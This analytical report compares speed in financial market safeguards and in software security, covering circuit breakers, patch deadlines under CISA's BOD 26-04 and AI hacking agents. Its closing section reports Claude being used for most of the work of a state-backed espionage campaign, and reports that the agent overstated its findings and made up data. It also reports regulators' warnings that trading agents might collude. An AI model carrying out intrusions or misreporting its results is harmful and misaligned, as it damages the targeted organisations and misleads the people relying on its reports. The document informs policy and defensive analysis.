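InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that the price bands set off 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds whose prices stay close to the value of the shares they hold because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. Many of those shares had not yet opened for trading, so arbitrageurs had no reliable value to work from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a big fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though all its stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds came from a surge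 in trading together with a withdrawal of orders.

ICI, the association of US fund companies, reported that some trading pauses began within a minute of a stock opening or reopening. If a stock reopens with few orders, it may trade at a bad price, hit the price band and pause again. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the home exchange hadn't set a new price. The *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Federal Register, 2017) made them wait for the home exchange to reopen the stock, unless the home exchange has a technical fault.

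People were too slow that morning both to sell and to buy. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that orders meant to limit clients' losses to 15% sold at around 30% down. Another adviser saw the low prices and tried to buy, but couldn't type the orders before prices recovered.

Halts can also speed up the fall they are meant to interrupt, because investors who expect one may sell early to avoid getting stuck. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a breaker and compares its predictions with market data. As prices approach the trigger, volatility and trading both rise sharply, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The rule pauses trading for 15 minutes, but it can also cause the market to reach the trigger sooner.

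The magnet effect can also pull prices up. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports on a small group of stocks that were at their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. On one measure, the paper reports, the ceiling's pull grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

In January 2016, China had a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both triggers went off on January 4 and again on January 7, and the authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market and added to volatility. The triggers were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. In the United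 States the gap is six percentage points, and in March 2020 no fall reached the second trigger. The halt on March 16 came one second after the market opened, too soon for a rush to sell during the trading day to have caused it.

### Checks before an order and kill switches

A circuit breaker has to detect a harmful process that is already running, whereas a check before each order has nothing to catch up with, because the order can't leave until the check is complete. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run such checks automatically and block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* includes these controls among recent improvements to the share market.

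The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight Capital, which had no automatic check to enforce the position limit on the account involved. A working check would have stopped Knight's order router almost at once. A router twice as fast would have reached the same limit sooner and been stopped there.

But such checks catch only what someone has thought to forbid. The big futures sale of May 2010 consisted of small, legitimate orders that the seller could afford. The danger lay in how other traders would respond, which a broker can't see by checking one customer's orders.

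A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. European Union rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. If a person has to press it, the switch helps the firm stop trading faster but doesn't help it notice the problem sooner. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so if its staff had understood the problem after five minutes and had a working switch, they might have kept the loss near $50 million.

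A firm that uses a kill switch to stop trading still holds whatever it has already bought, and everyone else loses a possible buyer. The switch protects that firm, but if many firms use theirs at the same time, market conditions may worsen, as they did when trading systems shut themselves off in May 2010.

### Making small speed advantages worthless

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim objected that exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, which rewards whoever is first by even a millionth of a second. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them in an auction at a single price.

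A dealer can lose money to equally fast rivals even when everyone sees the news at the same moment. Suppose a share is worth $100 and six equally fast firms follow it. One acts as dealer, offering to buy a share at $99.99 or sell one at $100.01, so it earns 1 cent on each share that an ordinary investor trades. News then raises the share's value to $100.10. The dealer rushes to cancel its old offer to sell while the other five rush to buy at $100.01. Each firm has a one in six chance of being first, so the dealer loses 9 cents five times out of six, an average loss of 7.5 cents per piece of news.

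Suppose ordinary investors trade nine shares between one piece of news and the next. On average, the dealer earns 9 cents from them, loses 7.5 cents in the race and keeps 1.5 cents. Each of the other five firms wins 9 cents one time in six, so it also averages 1.5 cents. If the dealer's two prices were closer together, racing would pay better than dealing, so nobody would deal. If they were further apart, another firm would offer investors a better price. The gap therefore settles at 2 cents, and everything the six firms earn comes from investors.

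If all six firms became twice as fast, each would still win one race in six and investors would pay exactly the same. If only one did, it would win every race, so the others have to keep buying faster equipment. Real trading between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund followed much the same pattern. Budish and colleagues found that the typical chance of a risk-free profit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, an acceleration factor of about 14, yet the profit per trade hardly changed.

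With an auction every tenth of a second, a firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the dealer gains an advantage only if the news comes so close to the auction that the firm's order arrives in time but the dealer's cancellation does not. That happens one time in a thousand. Even then, if several fast firms want the same share, they have to bid against each other, and the price rises toward $100.10. The dealer loses little and no longer needs to charge investors for the risk.

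The cost of the races was hard to measure because ordinary market records show only the orders that succeeded. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 days in the fall of 2015 and covered all the stocks in the FTSE 350 index.

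Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the stock of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms took part so often that they had over 80% of both the wins and the losses.

The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step, but together races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races would make it 17% cheaper to trade at short notice, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The study measured races in London directly, but its worldwide figure extrapolates to exchanges with different rules and traders. Budish co-wrote both the proposal and the study, though the data could easily have shown that races were rare.

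Budish and colleagues argued in a letter to the CFTC that auctions should also make mini flash crashes less likely, because dealers who lose less to races can offer more shares at each price. Henrichs and colleagues' finding that a shortage of orders causes most price jumps supports this argument. The effect of auctions remains a prediction, and one oversized order could still move the price a long way in an auction.

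Speed bumps, which are deliberate delays, address the same problem more cheaply. The best known is at IEX, a US exchange that sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable to delay them by 350 millionths of a second. This works because IEX receives prices from other exchanges without that delay and can update certain waiting orders before a fast trader reaches them. If everything were delayed equally, the same firm would still arrive first.

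The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha chose another exemption in 2015. It delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but let dealers who posted certain kinds of offer cancel them at once. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that dealers on Alpha benefited while trading across the Canadian market became more expensive. But Lisa Anderson and colleagues, in the Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence of higher costs across the market. Both papers describe an advantage for one side of the trade more than a general slowdown, and the effect of such a rule depends on which side gets the advantage.

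Speed bumps and frequent auctions don't give people time to intervene. A blink lasts hundreds of times longer than IEX's delay, and even a tenth of a second is too short for a person to understand an order and stop it. These rules change which machine wins a trade, but supervisors still need halts or automatic checks to keep up.

### What financial authorities say about AI agents

Regulators are now asking whether these rules will still work against AI agents, programs that decide and act with little supervision. IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, published a consultation, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), and followed it in May 2026 with a toolkit for supervisors that covers AI agents. The tools are non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The Financial Stability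 Board, which coordinates national authorities, has focused more on hacking. ICMA's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker* summarizes an August 2026 letter in which the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, singled out cyber risk.

The Bank of England has gone furthest toward new trading rules. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a wait-and-see approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations with a focus on herding, where many agents make the same trade at the same time. In the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, officials said they expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms adopt more advanced AI.

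Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a June speech to central bankers, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). A news report carried by Euronext quotes her as saying that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if AI models went wrong. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden asked whether the financial system could "observe and contain" what agents do.

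Observing the fault may be the harder part. A 7% price fall is easy to measure, but somebody has to decide that a model is faulty, and at Knight the damage was done before anyone had. If many firms relied on the same model, switching it off would also remove many buyers and sellers at once. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch regulator AFM asks whether authorities need more powers for cases where models disrupt a market through their interactions. Then there might be no single faulty model to switch off.

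*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of orders. The committee's assessment that month raised similar concerns about agents that respond to the same information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

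These warnings describe what could happen, and they concern similar behavior more than speed. Trading programs were already competing over millionths of a second in 2015, so AI agents have little room to place orders faster. They may speed up the work that comes before an order. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, speaking at the same conference as Breeden, pointed out that AI makes it quicker to write, test and launch trading strategies (Adrian, 2026). A supervisor who used to have months to study a new strategy might have days. Adrian also worried that automated trading would spread from busy exchanges to markets where circuit breakers and kill switches work less well.

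### Which rules need a central exchange

Adrian's concern applies well beyond finance. US shares trade on many exchanges, so a market-wide halt needs a shared signal and a legal duty on every exchange to obey it. Price bands also need one agreed reference price for each stock. If traders could move to a market outside the system, they would go there during a halt. Bonds and currencies often trade directly between banks and their customers, and nobody can halt all of that trading.

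Frequent auctions and speed bumps depend even more on an exchange, because someone has to control the order in which messages take effect. They also work best against competitors who want the same thing. An attacker racing a defender isn't trying to be first in an exchange's queue.

Checks before an action and kill switches need much less cooperation, since a broker can check its own orders and a firm can disconnect its own program without anyone else's help. Outside finance, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse a request before the model acts on it, or cut off a user. But it can do neither once somebody has downloaded a model and runs it elsewhere. Brokers install checks because the SEC can fine them and because they don't want to lose money by accident, but somebody who means to cause harm has neither reason to install them.

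Much of the damage in markets can also be undone, an advantage few fields share. Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of May 2010, and options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts of March 2020, so even a late response can help. Proposals to pace AI research would need some substitute for the shared signal and the duty to obey it. In software security, no authority can order every attacker to stop for 15 minutes while defenders repair a flaw, and stopping an attacker doesn't bring back data already copied.

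## The shrinking time between disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation

Software companies try to get the repair for a flaw to users before attackers can exploit it. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company writes a patch to fix it and publishes the patch with a short description of the problem. From this disclosure, users learn what to repair, but attackers also learn where to look. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is still open to an exploit, a working means of attacking the flaw.

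Two worms, Code Red and Slammer, come close to a natural experiment in speed. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. David Moore and colleagues measured their spread. On July 19, 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and early on the number doubled about every 37 minutes. On January 25, 2003, the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

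The number of computers infected by Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast as the number infected by Code Red. The difference mattered to anyone who could react within a few hours. A technician who heard about Code Red early in the outbreak still had time to disconnect a server. Slammer started at about half past midnight on a Saturday, New York time, and had nearly finished spreading before anyone could have woken the technicians. The difference didn't matter to an organization that needed a week to react, because both worms were too fast for it. The comparison is imperfect because the worms attacked different programs and far fewer computers had the flaw that Slammer used.

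Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It measures how long users have to prepare, which is separate from how fast an attack runs once it has started. Users had a few weeks to install the patch before the Code Red worm and about six months before Slammer, which spread faster. A computer with the right patch was safe from either worm at any speed.

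### Google's figures

The best-known figures for time to exploit come from Google, which owns the security firm Mandiant. Google's analysts count the days from the release of the patch to the first known attack, so the number is negative if the attack came first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. For periods in between, Google reported 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023.

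The latest figure, an average of −7, appeared in Mandiant's annual report on the attacks it investigates. The report's statistics come from investigations of targeted attacks between January and December 2025 (*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, 2026). Organizations tend to hire Mandiant after serious break-ins, so its cases probably include too few minor ones. In *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's head of consulting, Kutscher (2026), interprets the figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", but doesn't say how many flaws the average covers.

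The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose that attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth flaw 100 days before it. Users had a short time to install the patch for nine of the ten flaws, yet the mean is −8.2 days. The median is 2 days, so a tracker that reports medians would give a very different figure for the same attacks.

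Other evidence supports Kutscher's reading here. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Google counted 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited, and 97 of them were zero-days. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were also zero-days.

Trackers also measure time to exploit from different dates. If the first attack comes on June 1, the disclosure on June 5 and the patch on June 12, time to exploit is −4 days counted from the disclosure and −11 days from the patch. Trackers cover different flaws, too. Most published flaws never appear in a known attack, so no average includes them. Among the rest, a tracker that looks hard for zero-days will get a lower average than one that mostly records attacks on old equipment.

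Recent years can also look faster than they were, because some of their flaws haven't been exploited yet. Suppose attackers always exploit half of each year's flaws after 10 days and the other half after 400. An analyst who looks at flaws published six months ago sees only the quick half and gets an average of 10 days. For flaws published three years ago, the same analyst gets 205 days. The apparent drop comes entirely from the shorter wait. Analysts can reduce this bias by waiting equally long before calculating each year's figure, and the bias can't produce a negative number.

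### Two tempting conclusions

It is tempting to read the fall from 63 days to −7 as attackers exploiting published flaws ever faster. That can't be the whole explanation. Let z be the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days, L the average number of days by which attackers beat the patch on those, and T the average delay after the patch on the others. The overall average is

(1 − z)T − zL.

If attackers exploited every published flaw the moment its patch came out, T would be zero and the average would be −zL, which is negative only if there are zero-days.

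An average time to exploit that includes zero-days can fall because attackers exploit published flaws faster or because their head start on zero-days grows. Suppose that 60% of exploited flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit an average of 20 days before the patch, and that they exploit the rest an average of 30 days after it. The overall average is 0 days. If the 30 days shrink to 12.5, the average falls to −7. It also falls to −7 if the 30 days don't change but the head start on zero-days grows from 20 days to about 32. The head start can grow because attackers find flaws earlier, victims take longer to notice, or the software company takes longer to write a patch.

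A more negative average can therefore reflect attackers' patience. A spy who quietly uses an unknown flaw for 200 days before the patch lowers the average far more than a criminal who breaks in the day before it. In Mandiant's cases, intruders who used one spying tool stayed hidden for 393 days on average.

Switching from published flaws to zero-days is also a change of method, since the attacker has to find or buy a flaw that nobody has announced. Only the shorter delay on published flaws counts as a speed-only gain. Google's average combines the two changes, so it can't show how large the speed-only part is.

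AI probably didn't cause most of the fall, which happened when language models could do little hacking on their own. The average time to exploitation halved from 63 days to 32 in the period that ended in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. By 2023 it was down to 5 days, a drop of 58 of the 70 days it would lose by 2025. Kutscher reports that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their work in 2025, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human and organizational failures. The series ends before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the effect of the strongest models.

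Mandiant's report describes an even larger acceleration that doesn't seem to need AI. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and pass the access to other groups, which then steal or lock up data. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, an acceleration factor of at least 1,300. The groups became faster by changing their method. According to Mandiant, they now coordinate directly and prepare for the handover during the break-in, whereas the first group used to sell the access later.

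How much a faster handover helps attackers depends on how quickly the victim responds. Help Net Security reports that organizations that discovered intrusions themselves took about nine days to do so. At that pace, a handover that comes eight hours sooner makes little difference. But it hurts a security team that used to investigate minor alerts the same day and could remove the first group before the second arrived. Mandiant therefore advises treating minor alerts as urgent.

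### Slower patching

Meanwhile, defenders have become slower. The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study found that the median time to fix a flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43. The study tracked flaws in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's finding that organizations completely fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

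A simple calculation shows how the two trends combine. As an illustration, assume that patching is exponential, meaning that half of the remaining systems get the patch every 43 days. The share still open after t days is then

2^(−t/43).

By Google's figures, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2023. On day 5, 92% of systems are still vulnerable, compared with 36% on day 63, so an attacker who arrives on day 5 finds about two and a half times as many targets.

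With the older median of 32 days, 26% of systems would be open on day 63 and 90% on day 5. The slowdown in patching therefore matters a lot against slow attackers and very little against fast ones. Modest improvements don't help much against fast attackers either. If defenders patched twice as fast as they do now, 85% of systems would still be open on day 5. To get back to 36%, they would have to halve the number of open systems every 3.4 days. That is 12.6 times as fast as now, the same factor by which attackers sped up when they went from 63 days to 5.

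The illustration probably overstates how quickly defenders patch. If organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, the 43-day median presumably covers only the fixes they finished. If 26% of systems get the patch on the exponential schedule and the rest never do, 83% are still unpatched on day 63. Real patching is also uneven, because some computers update themselves overnight while others run machinery that can stop only twice a year.

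Patching is still worthwhile after a zero-day attack, because time to exploit measures only the first attack, and others may follow. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited the 2025 Microsoft flaw before a patch existed, and three more did so afterward. An organization that installed the patch immediately was safe from the later attackers, provided nobody had already broken in. But only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with an exploit. Patching would not have stopped many of the others, which began with a deceptive phone call or a stolen password.

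AI may be slowing defenders down by finding more flaws for them to fix. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. This increase in volume can lengthen response times even if nobody finds any single flaw faster, because the same staff have more changes to test. Each additional fix adds something that might break, though the work doesn't grow eightfold because one update can carry many fixes.

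### The US directive of June 2026

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a binding order that gave civilian federal agencies new deadlines for patching. In announcing the order, BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) warned that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". The order replaced a rule from 2021. According to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from the security company Tenable, the old rule allowed 14 days for most flaws in CISA's catalog and six months for the oldest, regardless of how dangerous each one was.

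The new deadline for a flaw depends on four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, by DePinto and Wang, reproduces the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers. Arranging the deadlines in pairs shows how much they depend on automation.

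| Publicly exposed | Known exploited | Control gained | Deadline if attackers can automate every step | Deadline if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
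| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | 60 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next system upgrade |

Automation shortens the deadline in six of the eight pairs. The question is nearly the same as whether an attack has a human bottleneck, so it matters that the directive covers all the steps.

The question of whether an exploit can be automated doesn't measure time, since an automated exploit that takes a week gets the same answer as one that takes a second. The question also covers scale, because an attacker can run an automated exploit against thousands of systems at once. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit "autonomously" and "en masse". "Autonomously" suggests speed and "en masse" suggests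 numbers. A shorter deadline helps with both, so CISA hardly needs to separate them for patching.

The automation question may become less useful as AI improves, because more exploits will run without a person. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, has told providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. If agencies made the same assumption, the right-hand column of the table would no longer apply and no flaw could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 60% of flaws could wait that long and only 1% had a three-day deadline. Without that option, many agencies would have far more flaws to fix by a deadline, which would defeat the directive's aim of letting staff ignore minor ones.

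Agencies can also gain time by taking an exposed system off the internet, which may extend the deadline from three days to 14, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The agency then loses the use of that system. But CISA can also shorten a deadline overnight by adding a flaw to its catalog.

Agencies must check for intruders because attackers may have broken in before the patch was installed, and patching alone might not remove them. CISA's guidance suggests that agencies collect evidence before they apply the patch, start analyzing that evidence within 24 to 48 hours, and produce a report by hour 72.

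### Objections to the deadlines

According to FedRAMP, agencies must start meeting the deadlines on December 7, 2026, so there is no record yet of how many can. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and raises the concern that people will mistake them for a schedule for every organization.

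Tod Beardsley used to run the catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, he doubted that more than a hundred agencies could all meet a three-day deadline today. He also expects such deadlines to come up often. runZero counted 31 flaws in the catalog that had received one by June 10. Even if only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline, a large agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its computers would have 1,000 urgent repairs to make. Beardsley's employer sells tools for this work, but his former job at CISA gives his doubts some weight.

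Beardsley also objects that "publicly exposed" is harder to define than it looks. Suppose somebody discovers a flaw that could make a system's firewall let everyone through. The system isn't exposed yet, but it is less safe than the agency thought. It's unclear whether the deadline should change before anyone has attacked the firewall.

The Wiley Rein lawyers point out that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch or with attacks that happen before CISA lists the flaw, which seems to me the most serious gap.

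Google's average time to exploitation is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, and faster patching can shorten the exposure in these cases but not eliminate it. If attackers start a week before the patch is released and an agency installs it on day 3, they have ten days to exploit the flaw. They would have had 21 days under the old 14-day rule, and would have 50 at Verizon's median of 43 days. The shorter deadline greatly reduces exposure in this example, but even instant patching would leave seven days.

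The 2021 rule was also weakly enforced. According to SecurityWeek, it required agencies to report on the catalog's flaws "without penalizing those that did not meet the deadlines".

### The outages of November 2026

Patching quickly also carries a risk, because a patch changes a working system and is more likely to break it when there is less time for testing. A series of failures in November 2026 drew attention to that risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the cause each organization gave.

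Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. The company blamed a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI wasn't the cause but didn't say what the fix was for. On November 13 a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on November 16, and Apple blamed an internal update for failures the next day.

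Also on November 17, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network for classified messages. This outage has the clearest link to security patching, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched PHP, a programming language used on many websites. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption but cites sources who said intelligence work continued.

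Clayton did not say that the patching was rushed, and the NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance". The alert about PHP had come out the month before, so the agency wasn't working to a three-day deadline. AI's role is also less certain than many headlines implied. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's patching.

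The claim about haste comes mainly from anonymous sources. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report in which three people said that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the rushed patching of flaws found by AI. A congressional official told the newspaper that organizations were pushing through many patches at once. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that Brian Moynihan publicly blamed recent banking glitches on security patching prompted by AI.

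Officials rejected the idea of a single cause. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Clayton told a House committee these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The government and the companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes another explanation from Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, who said "new technology" had gone on top of very old computer systems. Old systems would make any patch riskier, whether or not staff hurried.

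CISA's new directive can't have caused the NSA's outage, because it doesn't cover national security systems. It doesn't apply to banks or software companies either, and its deadlines had not yet taken effect. The outages are better evidence about the general risk of changing many systems at once. They don't show how often patches fail, since nobody reports the patches that worked.

An invented example shows why it can make sense to rush some patches and delay others. Suppose an exposed system has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack each day, and an attack would cost $10 million. Patching on day 3 instead of day 14 avoids about $110,000 in expected losses. If less testing adds a 2% chance of a $2 million outage, rushing has an expected cost of $40,000 and is worthwhile. For a system that outsiders can't reach, the daily chance of a successful attack might be a tenth as high. Rushing then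 saves only about $11,000, so it is better to wait. The directive's tiers follow the same reasoning.

In 2002, between the Code Red and Slammer worms, Steve Beattie and colleagues compared the risk of an attack with the risk of a faulty patch. They concluded that the best times to install a patch were 10 or 30 days after its release, by when other users had usually discovered any faults. Waiting ten days would have been safe against both worms, but it is too long if an attacker exploits the flaw on day 5. To be protected in that case, users have to install the patch before others have found out whether it works.

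## AI agents in hacking and code-breaking, and whether they are faster or newly able

Most of the fall in time to exploit happened before AI agents could do much hacking. Since then, agents have carried out large parts of real break-ins, helped set code-breaking records and written proofs that software is safe. One way to sort these gains is to ask whether a well-funded team of experts could have done the same work with more time. If so, the AI saved time or labor; otherwise, it added a new capability. Nobody runs that test, so the answer is usually a judgment.

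### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

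Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per break-in. In one stage the company describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

People therefore did little to slow the attack down. If Claude works for two hours and the operator for six minutes, the total is 126 minutes. A model ten times as fast would cut that to 18 minutes, an acceleration factor of 7. But this calculation leaves out any time Claude spent waiting for an operator to return. Operators also had to check Claude's results carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data.

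Anthropic didn't say how long a human team would have needed, so nobody can calculate the campaign's overall speedup. Its main evidence of speed is that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, a pace Anthropic called "simply impossible to match" for human hackers. The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

Even the corrected figure reflects both speed and the number of copies running, because Claude worked on several targets at once. Three requests a second, spread over 30 targets, would be one request per target every ten seconds. One human team couldn't sustain three requests a second, but thirty teams would come much closer.

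Some critics of the alarm about AI hacking argue that AI is speeding up familiar techniques. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerated Cyber-Attacks Aren’t New, But They Are Faster* says that AI "is not inventing new forms of cyber-attack". The article is about a later model than the one used in the 2025 campaign, but Anthropic's account of that campaign supports the same view. The attackers mostly used ordinary security software, and their own programming "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, also reported researchers' warnings that advanced models can speed up complex intrusions.

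A well-funded team with more time could almost certainly have done the same, since a government can hire thirty teams of hackers. Whether AI adds only speed or a new capability therefore depends on the attacker. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale, which would be a new capability for a small gang without the necessary skills. The campaign isn't evidence that this has happened, because the group behind it was well resourced.

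It is also unclear how much spies gain from speed. In the break-ins Mandiant investigated, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Kutscher says criminals want immediate impact, while spies want to stay in the network. A spy who has 122 days before discovery and needs a week to reach the data has 115 days left to use it. Cutting that week to four hours would add only about 6% to the 115 days.

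Spies may gain more from copies of an AI agent, which let the same staff watch more organizations. But activity on that scale can also expose them. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, so a quieter group might have gone undetected for longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic didn't release it publicly, to reduce the risk of misuse. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, the program that gave the model to a few major technology companies. These companies could look for and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model,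 so in the race model the defenders start first.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently and reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

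The 20 hours is how long the task would take a person, not how long Mythos took. Tom Quinn of the technology site DIGIT reports that Mythos worked much faster than a human. But the simulated networks had weak defenses, and AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. The result shows that Mythos can complete such an attack, but not that it can do so before an alert defender steps in.

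Experts could have completed the 32-step simulated attack in a few working days, so Mythos only saves them time, but completing it was a new capability for AI systems. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stopped making progress long before it reached AISI's limit on how much text a model can read and write during an attack. Like Vinge's dog, it wouldn't have done better with more time. In another simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model ever completed it.

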